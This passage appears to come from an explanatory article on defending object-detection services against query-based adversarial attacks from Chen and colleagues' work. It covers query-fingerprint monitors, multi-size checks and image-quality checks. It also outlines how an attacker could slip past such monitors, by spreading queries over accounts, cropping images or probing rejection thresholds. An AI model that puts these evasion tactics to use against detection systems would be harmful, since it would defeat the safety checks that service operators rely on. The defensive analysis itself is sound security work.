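The operator can also look for query attacks by storing a short fingerprint of each image the service receives and checking for long runs of similar ones. The search for faded objects should be easy to spot this way, because it uses up to 4,000 queries and the later ones are all slightly different versions of the same photograph.

This kind of monitor could stop an attack before the attacker has a finished image, whereas an output cap or context check acts only on the detections. But it does not help against an attacker who sends only one image, prepared on a surrogate, and it would have little time to detect an attack that adjusts surrogate weights with two to five queries.

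An attacker could also spread the search over several accounts, or crop and shift the images so that their fingerprints differ. If the service rejects suspicious images, the attacker could use the rejections to estimate how similar queries can be, then keep them just different enough to pass. However, larger changes between queries would make the detector's answers less useful for fading a particular object.

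False alarms are a particular problem for object detection. A fixed surveillance camera sends thousands of nearly identical images every day, so a monitor that works well for a service where people upload separate photographs could flag ordinary video as an attack. Chen and colleagues did not include such a monitor in their tests on open detectors, so its effect on their search is unknown.

### Untested proposals

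In *Steal Now and Attack Later*, Chen and colleagues propose defending against their attack by using more than one input size, checking context and checking image quality, but they tested none of these defences.

Because ghosts may disappear when an image shrinks, an operator could run the detector at two input sizes and ignore objects that appear at only one of them. This could also discard small or distant real objects, and running the detector twice adds work to every frame. An attacker who knows both sizes could search for ghosts that appear at both, though the search would need more queries or succeed less often.

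An image-quality check would look for the noise, odd colours or faint outlines that the attack leaves behind. It should work best at a budget of 32, where people would probably notice the changes too. At a budget of 8, the changes are harder to detect, but the attack rarely worked. Even a check that catches only conspicuous changes could therefore stop most successful attacks, provided it doesn't also reject photographs taken in rain, in poor light or through a dirty lens.
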